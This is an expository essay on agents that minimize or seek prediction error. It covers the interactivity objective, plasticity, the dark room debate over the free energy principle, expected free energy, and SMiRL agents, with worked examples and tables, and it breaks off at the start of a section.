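The test environment is Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about each cell and its two neighbours. With an infinite row, the rule can carry out any computation. In the simulation, a neural network received the states of 16 of 32 cells and predicted them up to 16 steps ahead. The hidden cells gradually influenced the visible ones, so longer forecasts were harder. Doubling the network's size roughly halved its error on the longer forecasts. Some networks also stopped learning although nobody had frozen them, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Pulling their weights back towards their starting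 values helped.

### Interactivity

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proposes an objective that requires an agent to keep learning. The paper describes the agent as a small program running inside a much larger computation, which is its environment. The environment is always larger than the agent, whatever the agent's size. One example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which patterns can act as computers.

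The objective is called interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given sequence. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program can do little better than list them. If an agent's behaviour is its sequence of observations and actions, then

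interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour).

The second term is the length of the shortest program when the past is available as input. An agent that repeats one action and always sees the same thing has low interactivity because both terms are small. An agent that acts at random also has low interactivity, because both terms are large and nearly cancel. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex but can be predicted from the past.

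Algorithmic complexity is uncomputable in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction error. Their agent has a value function v that predicts its own discounted future behaviour. This has the form of a general value function, with the agent's observations and actions as the signal. If bₜ is the behaviour at time t and θ stands for the parameters of v, the temporal-difference error is

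δₜ₊₁(θ) = bₜ₊₁ + γv(bₜ₊₁; θ) − v(bₜ; θ).

This is the gap between a prediction and a better-informed one made a step later, after part of the outcome is known. The agent's interactivity is then approximately the sum, over a number of future steps, of

(static error)² − (dynamic error)².

The static error comes from a copy of the value function frozen at its current parameters, and the dynamic error comes from a copy that keeps learning as it predicts the same stream. Learning progress instead compares an agent's error with its own earlier error.

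The original definition measures how much the past helps in predicting the future, whereas the approximation measures how much further learning would help. Suppose an agent has memorized 1,000 random bits and plays them in a loop forever. The next 1,000 bits have a complexity of about 1,000 bits on their own but close to zero given the past, so the agent's interactivity is about 1,000 bits under the original definition. Under the approximation, the score is zero once the value function has learned the loop, because further learning would not improve its predictions.

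### Three short streams

The approximation is easy to compute when the predictor is a single number that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each new observation. With γ set to 0, the temporal-difference error is just the error in predicting the next observation.

For the stream 1, 2, 3, the frozen copy always predicts 0, and its squared errors are 1, 4 and 9. The learning copy predicts 0, then 0.5, then 1.25. Its errors are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and their squares add up to 6.31.

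| Observations | Static error | Dynamic error | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 14 | 6.31 | 7.69 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 3 | 4.81 | −1.81 |

The first stream could come from an agent that always takes the same action. Its prediction error and interactivity are both zero, so the measure does not reward easy predictions. In the second stream, the observations drift steadily, and the learning copy can partly track them. In the third, learning makes the predictions worse, because each update moves the prediction towards a value that is about to reverse.

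The third result depends on the predictor. A different predictor could multiply the previous observation by an adjustable weight, which should be −1 for an alternating stream. If the weight starts at 0, the observation before the stream was −1, and each update again halves the error, the dynamic error for +1, −1, +1 is 1.31 and the interactivity is 1.69. Once the weight reaches −1, the agent predicts the stream perfectly and its interactivity is zero.

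### Why stopping is suboptimal for this objective

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent seeking to maximize this approximate interactivity is limited by its finite capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning. In the proof, they treat the two ways of stopping separately.

If the value function is frozen, the static and dynamic copies are identical, so their errors cancel and interactivity is immediately zero. If only the policy is frozen, the agent's actions follow a fixed pattern, and the value function could converge on the best fixed prediction of that pattern. Further learning would then not reduce its error. To keep interactivity high, the agent has to keep changing its behaviour in ways that its value function can learn but has not yet learned.

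The argument about the policy is weaker than the one about the value function, because the value function may be too small to converge. The one-number predictor in the two-season example keeps changing even though the prices repeat exactly. An agent that produced those prices with a fixed policy would keep gaining from learning, although it might gain more with another policy.

The theorem also is not about reward or knowledge. Interactivity is defined as the benefit of continuing to learn, so an agent that stops learning can be expected to score poorly. On a given stream, though, stopping can score higher. A frozen predictor would score 0 on the alternating stream instead of −1.81. The theorem applies to an agent that can also choose its stream, and such an agent could produce one more like 1, 2, 3.

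### An experiment without an environment

To test learning algorithms, Lewandowski and colleagues built an agent that observes only its own actions. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, which the policy computes from the previous action. The agent uses a linear value function to predict its future actions.

At each step, the policy generates ten imagined future actions. One copy of the value function stays frozen along this sequence while another learns from it. The difference between their squared errors is the estimated interactivity, and the policy takes one gradient step to increase it. The agent then takes a real action, and the value function learns from the result. This trains the policy to produce actions that the current value function predicts badly but could quickly learn to predict.

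The experiment compared a deep linear policy network with a deep ReLU policy network. The linear network has several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, so it can represent only linear functions. The ReLU network sets negative values to zero between layers, which lets it represent far more functions. The linear network sustained its interactivity, while the ReLU network's interactivity collapsed. The linear network's actions looked like a wave whose shape kept changing. A fixed linear function could predict a short stretch of the wave, but predicting it for long required a function that kept learning. The ReLU network's actions had no predictable structure. Adding width to the linear network raised its interactivity slightly, and adding depth raised it a lot.

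These results do not show that ReLU networks are generally worse at continual learning. The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten imagined steps made them effectively forty layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could partly explain the difference. The value function was also linear in both cases, which may have made a linear policy's actions easier to follow.

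### Does high interactivity show knowledge?

Interactivity avoids one form of the problem of easy predictions, because an agent cannot score well by making its observations constant. But the experiment shows that a high score does not require knowledge of an environment. The agent scored well with no environment at all, and its value function learned how the agent's own policy was changing.

The same could happen in a real environment. A robot that waves its arm in a slowly changing pattern and predicts the arm's position could sustain high interactivity while learning nothing about the rest of the room. It would still have learned something about how its arm responds to commands, but its interactivity score would not measure how much.

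Low interactivity does not show a lack of knowledge either. An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked would have nothing left to learn, so its static and dynamic errors would be equal and its interactivity would be zero. An agent that knows nothing and always sees the same thing also scores zero. In the lever example, an agent that already knew p would score no higher by pressing than the ignorant agent scores by staying.

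The size of the score is also hard to interpret. If the one-number predictor starts at −10 instead of 0, its interactivity on the stream 1, 2, 3 rises from 7.69 to about 253, because the frozen copy's predictions are far off. Multiplying every observation by ten raises the original score a hundredfold. The experiment prevented this scaling problem by keeping the scale of the actions fixed, but a predictor with worse initial predictions can still score higher.

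Lewandowski and colleagues do not present interactivity as a measure of knowledge. They contrast it with rewards for information gain and write that its goal "is not to learn an accurate model of the world." They suggest that it could encourage exploration in an external environment, though estimating it there would require a model of the environment or a further value function. They also speculate that an agent that sustains a given level of interactivity has the capacity to learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximizes reward. The experiment didn't test this. Even if it is true, an agent with the capacity to learn about an environment may not have learned about it.

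Measuring interactivity also requires the agent to keep learning, whereas the random-action test in the lever example required learning to be off. Lewandowski and colleagues note that evaluating a frozen agent makes no sense for their objective. The random-action test measures what an agent knows now, while interactivity measures how much it gains by continuing to learn.

### Plasticity

A different way to ask whether an agent is still adapting is to measure how much its observations affect what it does. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from its observations to its actions. For n steps in one environment, with the agent acting first, this is

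plasticity = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n, and I is mutual information. Each term is the number of bits by which past observations reduce uncertainty about the next action, for someone who already knows the past actions. The full definition allows any two stretches of time and takes the highest value over a set of environments. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) works with the simpler case of one agent in one environment.

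An agent has zero plasticity if its actions don't depend on its observations. This includes an agent that always takes the same action, acts at random with fixed probabilities, follows a fixed schedule, or bases each action only on its own past actions. The agent in the interactivity experiment is of the last kind, so its plasticity is zero however high its interactivity is. Treating the copy of its last action as an observation doesn't change this, because the copy adds no information to the record of its actions.

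Plasticity therefore measures something that interactivity doesn't, but it isn't a measure of knowledge either. Suppose an agent observes a fair coin toss after each action and copies the result as its next action. Every action after the first carries one bit from the environment, so over ten steps the agent's plasticity is 9 bits, the highest possible with two actions. But the agent predicts nothing, and its rule for choosing actions never changes. Similarly, a thermostat has positive plasticity when the weather is unpredictable, although it never learns.

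Conversely, an agent can learn a great deal and have zero plasticity. For example, an agent that always stays put could build an accurate model of the weather from what it sees through a window. Its observations change its beliefs but not its actions. For such cases, Abel and colleagues suggest variants of the measure that track how observations influence the agent's internal state or its choice of policy. The weather-watching agent has positive plasticity under the first variant, and the thermostat has none under the second.

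Plasticity is also zero in a deterministic environment, though this case is less obvious. The agent's past actions completely determine what it observes, so the observations provide no information about its next action beyond what those actions already provide. An agent that explores a fixed maze and learns the way out therefore has zero plasticity. Adding more mazes to the set doesn't help, because the definition evaluates each environment separately and takes the highest value. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this result may seem puzzling. They explain that such an environment could not have turned out differently, so the agent had nothing to react to.

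They also prove that there is a trade-off between plasticity and empowerment, which is the information that flows the other way, from an agent's actions to its observations. An agent cannot have the maximum of both over the same period. Their example is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the first room, the light is random and the lever does nothing. The lever partly controls the light in the rooms between and completely controls it in the last. The first room allows the most plasticity and the last the most empowerment.

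Prediction error varies along the same row of rooms. A mouse that understood every room perfectly would still have an error of 1 bit per step in the first room, where the light is as random as a fair coin. In the last room, it could predict the light without error by pulling the lever at every step, but a mouse that understood only that room could do the same.

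## The dark room

A mouse in a dark, empty room could predict its observations accurately even without a lever. This room is the best-known example of easy prediction and comes from a debate about brains. Some theorists hold that minds aim above all to minimize prediction error. Critics reply that if this were true, people and animals would look for a dark, quiet place and stay there.

### Predictive processing and the free energy principle

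Predictive processing is a family of theories in which the brain keeps a model of the causes of its sensations, uses it to predict what it will sense next, and corrects it when the prediction fails. An animal can also reduce prediction error by acting to make its prediction come true. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, extends this idea to all living things. An organism stays alive only while its temperature, blood sugar and so on remain within certain limits, so it has to avoid states that are improbable for an organism of its kind.

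In this literature, the surprise of an observation is its log loss under the organism's model. It need not match the feeling of surprise. *The Problems with Prediction*, a philosophical survey of the debate, gives the example of an elephant appearing on stage during a magic show. The audience is astonished, although such things are fairly probable there.

An organism usually can't calculate surprise, because it would have to add up the probability of its observation over every possible cause. Free energy is a substitute that it can calculate. If o is the observation, x the hidden state of the world behind it, P the organism's model and Q its current beliefs about x, then

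F = E[log Q(x) − log P(o, x)],

where the average is over Q. Free energy is never lower than the surprise, −log P(o), and the two are equal when Q is exactly what Bayes' rule prescribes. Better beliefs bring free energy down towards the surprise, and actions can lower the surprise itself.

### From Thornton's puzzles to the dark room

The dark room debate grew out of a more general exchange. In *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* (2010), Chris Thornton pointed out that any sensation has several possible causes, and asked how an organism would choose among them. He also suspected that minimizing surprise was the whole explanation and that free energy added nothing. In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010), Friston answered that prior beliefs resolve the ambiguity, and that free energy matters because an organism can measure it but not surprise. Friston did not mention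 a dark room, but prior beliefs became central to the later debate.

Two years later, Thornton and Friston wrote a dialogue about the problem with the philosopher Andy Clark, *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012). In it, Thornton argues that the theory faces a dilemma because surprise depends on how an agent interprets its sensations. If agents may have any interpretation, any behaviour is unsurprising under some interpretation, and the theory is true by definition. If agents have no interpretation and simply register how often each sensation occurs, the theory is no longer true by definition, but it implies that agents should block out their senses or move to the nearest dark room.

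Sun and Firestone, in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), brought the argument to a wider audience of psychologists. They stress that a defender has to show why minimizing prediction error would make someone leave the room, not just why someone would leave. Two groups of researchers replied in the same journal, and Sun and Firestone answered both. Lundh (2026), in a review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, reports that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the argument in his most recent book. Lundh thinks it misses its target, for the reason Friston gave in 2012.

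### Surprise relative to a model

Friston replies in the dialogue that surprise exists only in relation to a model. A dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of the sensations s, which measures how varied they are. The free energy principle concerns H(s | m), the average surprise of those sensations for an agent with model m. Suppose an agent's model gives light a probability of 99% at any moment and darkness 1%. In a dark room, H(s) is zero because nothing changes. But each dark moment has a surprise of 6.6 bits, compared with about 0.01 bits for a light moment, so the agent should leave the room to reduce its surprise.

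Some agents should stay in the dark room. Friston and colleagues give the example of troglophiles, animals that evolved to live in caves and whose models presumably lead them to expect darkness. Friston accepts that this makes the free-energy principle partly tautological, since it implies that dark-room agents can exist only if they can survive in dark rooms. He says the tautology is deliberate and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms are here because they are fit and fit because they are here.

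The reply works only if the agent keeps expecting light while it is in the dark. An agent that learns from experience soon finds the dark room easy to predict. Suppose its starting model is equivalent to having seen 99 light moments and one dark one. After 98 moments in the dark, it gives darkness a probability of one half, and the surprise has fallen from 6.6 bits to 1. After 890 moments in the dark, the probability is 90% and the surprise is 0.15 bits.

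Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who makes a similar point about hunger. Someone who lies in a dark room with eyes shut will get hungry, but the hunger is no surprise: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die." Defenders answer that the body expects to be fed, so hunger conflicts with a deep prediction even when it is foreseeable.

In this answer, "prediction" can mean a forecast, which is what the agent thinks will happen, or a set point, which is what it acts to bring about. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but the heating is broken, someone who knows this can correctly forecast 15 degrees for tomorrow. The forecast error is then zero, but the temperature is 5 degrees from the set point. A starving person in a dark room likewise has accurate forecasts and an unmet set point. According to this answer, the person would leave because of the error measured against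 the set point. The forecasts, which are the predictions that could show knowledge of the environment, are still accurate.

### Can self-prediction explain anything?

Friston has also argued that people find dark rooms surprising "because we do not expect to occupy dark rooms". On this view, agents make predictions about themselves, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms", and leave to make them true. Sun and Firestone accept that this solves the original problem, but they worry that the same kind of explanation would fit any behavior. One could say that people dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

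They compare this to a 1950s dispute between the psychologist B. F. Skinner and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, the tendency to repeat what has been rewarded. Chomsky asked why children imitate the sounds of cars when nobody rewards them for it. Skinner answered that the children reinforce themselves. Chomsky objected that if whatever a person likes doing counts as reinforcing, the word no longer explains anything.

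In the dialogue, Thornton makes the same complaint using four imaginary robots that film football matches. All four minimize surprise but calculate probabilities differently. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its image. The robot that expects ordinary stadium colours tries to sharpen the blob's outline and crashes into a barrier. The one that expects images made of blobs does nothing. The one that expects fine texture wanders off and ends up watching a tartan flag in a back room. The last robot understands football, recognizes the blob as a pink elephant, and flees.

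Clark replies that selection would limit the options, because only robots with a suitable measure of surprise would survive. Friston goes further, arguing that for any environment, exactly one model has the lowest average free energy. Clark doubts this, since many species live in the same wood and each seems well adapted to it. Thornton expects computer simulations to decide the question. Researchers have since built agents that minimize surprise.

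The theory can avoid the charge of triviality by allowing other motives. *The Problems with Prediction* describes "mixed" theories, in which minimizing surprise drives some actions and a separate system pursues rewards. An agent with both would leave the dark room to eat. But much of the theory's appeal was that a single principle explained both perception and action, and a mixed theory loses that advantage.

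If minimizing surprise is the only motive, it also has to explain why animals seize unusual opportunities. The survey quotes the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, who ask whether someone who has been poor all her life should refuse a winning lottery ticket because wealth would be surprising. The survey suggests that a deeper expectation, of being fed or of acquiring resources, outweighs the expectation of poverty. This may be right, but it adds an expectation to fit the behaviour, as Sun and Firestone feared.

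### Optimistic predictions

In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond to the charge of triviality by saying more about where set points come from. They argue that agents have to be optimistic. The body predicts adequate blood sugar even during a famine, and because the prediction is false, the agent looks for food. Some of these predictions are innate, and people acquire others through habit or from parents and peers.

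An agent can always remove a mismatch by giving up the prediction instead of acting on it. Sun and Firestone asked why a thirsty person would drink when it is easier to stop predicting a drink. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that it depends on precision, the confidence the brain assigns to a prediction or an error. The brain acts to fulfil a prediction it holds with high precision and revises one it holds with low precision. A hunger striker temporarily gives a political expectation higher precision than signals from the body. A child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics, and finds out otherwise, revises the expectation. On this account, goals and beliefs differ only in how readily evidence changes them.

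They also argue that ordinary psychology is open to the same charge of circularity. It explains giving to charity by a desire to be charitable, which is not obviously better. They claim their theory makes testable predictions once a researcher has specified the organism, its environment and its initial expectations.

*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) replies with an improved room, the "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip that keeps the occupant's blood chemistry in balance, a thermostat, and equipment for every other bodily need. The optimistic predictions about the body all come true there, yet most people would still want to leave. A defender can add more optimistic predictions, such as ones about friends and hikes, but Sun and Firestone object that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants. For an ascetic, the optimistic prediction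 is a day of solitary meditation, not a feast. They think optimism therefore brings back, under another name, the desires that the theory was supposed to replace with predictions.

Pessimistic predictions are also a problem for the idea that the brain acts to make its predictions come true. Someone who predicts drinking too much tonight may carry less cash or ask friends to intervene. If the idea were right, the prediction should make the person drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should help them do it. Similarly, people who predict a stock-market crash don't try to cause one. Sun and Firestone consider two replies. The person may not really hold the prediction, or may hold a more complicated one, such as "I'll drink too much unless I prevent it". The first reply requires people to be remarkably ignorant of their own predictions, and neither seems to cover every case.

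A third way out is to separate forecasts from set points. The drinker forecasts a bad evening but has a good one as the set point. This handles the example easily but is close to the old distinction between beliefs and desires. In the unpublished letter *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) notes that standard versions of the theory have no desires, drives or reward signals. Klein adds that animals often need to act quickly, while correcting a model by its errors takes time. If the error signal shows only that a prediction was wrong, the brain has to guess repeatedly, like a parent offering a toddler one food after another.

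### Curiosity in the long run

Explaining why people leave the dark room would not explain why they explore. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, treat these as separate questions. They regard the first as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". For the second, they propose that agents choose policies whose likely outcomes match a preferred distribution as closely as possible. The value of a policy is the entropy of its outcomes plus their expected utility, where an outcome's utility is the logarithm of its preferred probability. If an agent prefers four places equally, a policy that visits each a quarter of the time matches perfectly, while one that always visits the same place diverges from the preferred distribution by 2 bits. They suggest that this is why people like variety in chocolate bars more than in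 cars.

However, an agent that already knew everything about the four places would get the same credit for rotating among them, so credit for variety doesn't measure learning.

Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that leaving the room increases prediction error in the short term, but what the agent learns can reduce its error later. An agent that minimizes error over the long run should therefore explore.

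An agent that minimizes its total log loss can do better by trying something unfamiliar. Suppose it must press one of two levers at every step. The familiar lever yields 1 with a known probability of 85%, so the expected loss is 0.61 bits per press. The new lever is the one from the earlier example, with p either 0.1 or 0.9. Its expected loss is 1 bit on the first press, but its irreducible error is only 0.47 bits per press, and its expected total excess error is at most 1 bit. After eight presses, its expected total loss is lower than the familiar lever's. The agent should therefore switch if it looks eight steps ahead, but not if it looks only one or two steps ahead.

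The long-run argument fails if the agent can also stay put and observe 0 every time. Staying produces no error, so pressing the lever cannot reduce the agent's error, however far ahead it looks. Even if the agent knew that someone else would press the lever later, it would gain nothing by pressing first, because its total excess error would be the same on average whether it learned about the lever now or then. For an agent that cares only about forecast error, exploration is useful only if the results help it choose more predictable actions, and no action is more predictable than staying in a dark room. The argument therefore works only if something like hunger makes the room a bad place to remain.

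Sun and Firestone grant that minimizing error can be a reason to leave a dark room if the room is only a local minimum, with lower error available elsewhere. But they ask whether the agent is supposed to minimize error over a day, a lifetime or the history of the species. The period matters in the lever example, where the answer changes at around the seventh press. They also doubt that prediction explains much of what people value. People reread poems they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient may finally take a long-planned trip, though neither can do much to improve later predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail. They consider the free energy principle a framework for generating testable models, not itself a testable hypothesis.

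### Expected free energy

Seth and colleagues back up their argument with a formula. Future observations aren't available yet, so an agent that is planning has to average over the ones it predicts. In active inference, the theory of action that belongs to the free energy principle, agents usually choose the policy with the lowest expected free energy. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write it for a single future step as

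G(π) = E[log Q(x | π) − log P̃(o, x)].

Here Q(x | π) is the agent's prediction of the hidden state under policy π, before it sees the next observation. P̃ is a deliberately biased model in which the agent's preferred observations are likely. The average is over the states and observations the agent actually predicts under π.

The next step is to split the biased model into the preferred probability of the observation and the agent's belief about the state after seeing it, P̃(o, x) = P̃(o) Q(x | o). Substituting this gives

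G(π) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[D(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second contains the expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects the observation to change its beliefs. Because of the minus sign, minimizing G rewards information.

The original lever example, with staying allowed, shows how the two terms compete. Suppose the agent's preferences give 0 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.4. Staying always yields 0 and provides no information. Pressing yields 0 or 1 with equal probability and provides 0.531 bits of information.

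| | Preference term (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Expected free energy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.737 | 0 | 0.737 |
| Press | 1.029 | 0.531 | 0.498 |

The agent presses. If it plans only one step ahead, it keeps pressing until the 1s outnumber the 0s, which leaves it 90% sure that p is 0.9, or until the 0s lead by two, which leaves it about 99% sure that p is 0.1. Further information is then worth too little, so the agent goes back to staying.

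With a stronger preference for 0, the agent would never have started pressing. If the preferred probability of 0 is 0.8, staying scores 0.322 and pressing scores 0.791, and the agent chooses the lower score. The choice switches from pressing to staying at a preferred probability of about 0.68. The information term can therefore get an agent out of a dark room, but only if the agent's preference for the dark is not too strong.

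### Where the information term comes from

In their reply, Seth and colleagues write that terms promoting exploration "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism". If so, curiosity would follow from minimizing free energy. Three of its co-authors, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, had reached a less favourable conclusion in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which the reply cites.

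They begin with the usual justification for expected free energy. Organisms minimize free energy, so the only consistent belief an organism can have about its own future actions is that they will minimize free energy too. Millidge and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish which formula measures free energy in the future. They argue that the natural candidate keeps the ordinary formula and simply averages it over predicted observations:

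FEF(π) = E[log Q(x | o) − log P̃(o, x)].

They call this the free energy of the future. It differs from G only in its first term, which uses the agent's beliefs after the observation instead of before it. The average gap between the two is exactly the information gain, so

G(π) = FEF(π) − information gain.

They conclude that the information term in expected free energy is "present by construction". They also show that the free energy of the future splits into two terms. One measures how well the hidden states account for the observations, and the other is the information gain, this time with a plus sign. So an agent that minimizes the free energy of the future tries to get what it prefers while learning as little as possible. Ordinary free energy contains a similar penalty, called complexity, for moving beliefs away from the prior.

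This penalty is easiest to see when the agent has no preferences and its biased model is just its ordinary model. The free energy of the future is then the expected log loss on the next observation. This loss is 0 bits for staying and 1 bit for pressing, so an agent that minimizes it one step ahead stays in the dark room. A Bayesian agent's expected excess error equals its expected information gain, so the penalty for learning is the error that a learner makes while it is still ignorant.

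The result is milder when preferences are over observations, as in the table. The penalty cancels part of the other term, leaving only the preference column. The agent is then indifferent to information, and it stays because 0.737 is less than 1.029.

The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences, so keeping it low also keeps that surprise low. Expected free energy is normally a lower bound, so an agent can reduce it by gaining information even while its expected surprise goes up, as happens in the table when the agent presses.

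Millidge and colleagues, who don't reject information-seeking, propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between the agent's predicted and preferred futures. It also subtracts an information term. But if the agent's beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly and its preferences concern only observations, that term cancels, leaving the mismatch between likely and preferred outcomes, the same quantity that Schwartenbeck and colleagues used. In the example, pressing the unknown lever then scores the same 0.03 bits as tossing a coin that the agent already knows to be fair, although the agent can learn something only from the lever.

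Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), summarizes the reply to Sun and Firestone in more cautious terms than the reply uses. It attributes the escape from dark rooms to the exploratory drives of expected free energy and similar objectives. This claim is about agents with those objectives, so it doesn't imply that every agent that minimizes prediction error in the long run will be curious.

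### When information makes no difference

Researchers are still working on how active inference should handle information. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) divides expected free energy into risk, ambiguity and novelty. Risk is the mismatch between the expected and preferred states. Ambiguity is how noisy the agent expects its observations to be, and novelty is how much it expects to learn about the world's fixed parameters, such as p. The paper also notes that the standard method scores fixed sequences of actions, so it can't represent a plan like "press once, and stop if the result is 1".

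*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) observes that most methods for minimizing expected free energy use specialized search procedures, though if the free energy principle is right, agents should be able to choose policies by the same kind of inference they use for perception. Kenny (2026), in *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, models both perception and action without expected free energy, using a single divergence between the agent's predictions and its model of the world. For perception, this divergence equals ordinary free energy. For action, it differs from one form of expected free energy by an entropy term.

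An information term can also be present and have no effect. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, starts from an earlier result by Magnus Koudahl, Wouter Kouw and Bert de Vries. They studied linear-Gaussian systems, a standard model in engineering in which the state changes linearly and all noise follows a bell curve. When the agent's actions simply add to the state, they shift it without changing how uncertain the agent is about it. For a single measured quantity, the expected information gain from the next observation is

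½ log₂((Σ + R)/R),

where Σ is the variance of the agent's prediction and R the variance of the sensor's noise. The agent's actions affect neither, so every policy earns the same amount of information and the term drops out of the comparison. Koudahl and colleagues concluded that agents minimizing the full expected free energy in these systems have no exploratory drive "under any circumstances".

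Corva shows that the drive returns if the sensor works better in some places than in others. In one example, Σ is 2 and the noise variance is 1 + x², where x is the agent's predicted position. The agent expects 0.79 bits of information if it stays at 0, where the noise variance is 1, but only 0.24 bits if it moves to 2, where the variance is 5. It therefore has a reason to prefer places where it can measure accurately, which Corva compares to switching on a light before searching a room.

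Friston has given nearly the same answer to the dark room problem. In a passage that Lundh quotes, Friston and colleagues say that the first thing anyone would do on entering a dark room is turn on the lights, because this resolves uncertainty. But resolving uncertainty about the room is a reason to light it, not to leave it. Once the agent has seen that the room is empty, looking around again yields no more information. To go outside, it must expect to learn something there. In Corva's example, staying yields more information.

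### Motivation and knowledge

The dark room argument was an objection to a theory of motivation. Critics asked how minimizing prediction error could explain why people eat, explore and write poetry, and the replies try to explain this. But the example also supports a narrower claim about knowledge, which most of the replies don't address: an agent can predict its observations accurately and still be unable to predict what it would observe if it acted differently.

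The cave animal's predictions are accurate but concern only the cave, and the fact that people would find a dark room surprising does not change this. Friston argues in the 2012 dialogue that an agent that minimizes surprise becomes an approximately optimal model of its environment, but he means the environment in which the agent is immersed. For the cave animal, that environment need not include anything beyond the entrance.

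Optimistic predictions are better evidence of knowledge when the agent has to fulfil them itself. An animal that keeps its blood sugar steady in a changing landscape probably knows something about where to find food. In the Homeostatic Room, the drip keeps the occupant's blood sugar steady, so the occupant's predictions about it come true just as reliably, even if the occupant has no idea how to find food or what the drip contains.

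The appeal to curiosity comes closest to answering the claim about knowledge, because an agent that seeks information can learn things its usual actions would not reveal. But its prediction error still does not show what it has learned. The agent in the table presses the lever a few times, becomes fairly sure of p, and returns to staying. It then predicts exactly as accurately as an agent that has never touched the lever. Similarly, a person who has lived in a city for years and one who has never been outside can sit in the same dark room and predict the next minute equally well.

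## Agents rewarded for avoiding surprise or for seeking it

Thornton expected computer simulations to settle what an agent that minimizes surprise would do. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) built agents rewarded only for avoiding surprise. Some learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, but under slightly different rules they learned to lose as fast as possible.

### The SMiRL reward

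SMiRL stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a record of the states it has seen in the current episode, meaning one run of the game, and fits a probability model p to them. When it arrives in a new state s, its reward is

r = log p(s).

The agent then adds s to the record, refits the model and chooses its next action. Each episode starts with an empty record.

The board in the Tetris experiment had 40 squares, and for each square the model stored the fraction of earlier frames in which a block filled it. If a square has been empty in nine frames out of ten, its fraction is 0.1. Finding it empty again adds log₂ 0.9, or −0.15 bits, to the reward, while finding it full adds log₂ 0.1, or −3.32 bits. The agent therefore does best by keeping the board similar to how it has looked so far.

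The policy receives the current state, the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, so it can account for how its actions will change the model. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot in changeable weather. Building a shelter puts the robot in unfamiliar states at first, but the inside of the shelter soon becomes familiar and stays the same.

This kind of surprise differs from ordinary prediction error because the model ignores the order of states and the agent's actions. An agent that strictly alternates between two rooms could predict the next room with certainty, but SMiRL's model would give each room a probability of one half, for a surprise of 1 bit per step. Low surprise in this sense implies that the states are easy to predict, but the converse does not always hold.

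### Static and unstable environments

Many standard test environments are static. Little happens unless the agent carries out a deliberate sequence of actions, so it can keep its surprise low by doing nothing. Other environments are unstable. In Tetris, for example, blocks keep falling and fill the board unless the player clears rows.

Berseth and colleagues measured the difference by comparing the entropy of the states, a measure of their variety, under three policies: a random one, SMiRL, and a novelty seeker rewarded for unfamiliar observations. In a static world, a random agent should see little more variety than a SMiRL agent, and a novelty seeker much more. In an unstable world, a random agent should see about as much variety as a novelty seeker, and a SMiRL agent much less. They subtracted the random policy's entropy from each of the other two entropies and added the differences. A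 negative sum indicates an unstable environment.

| Environment | Novelty seeker minus random | SMiRL minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, "Defend the Line" | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, "Take Cover" | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

The sum is a rough guide. In Gravitar, SMiRL reduced entropy greatly, but the sum is positive because the novelty seeker raised entropy even more. Having lower entropy than a random agent is also weak evidence of skill, because a random agent wanders around, and an agent that stood still in a quiet room would have lower entropy too. A comparison with an agent that does nothing would be more informative.

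### What the SMiRL agents learned

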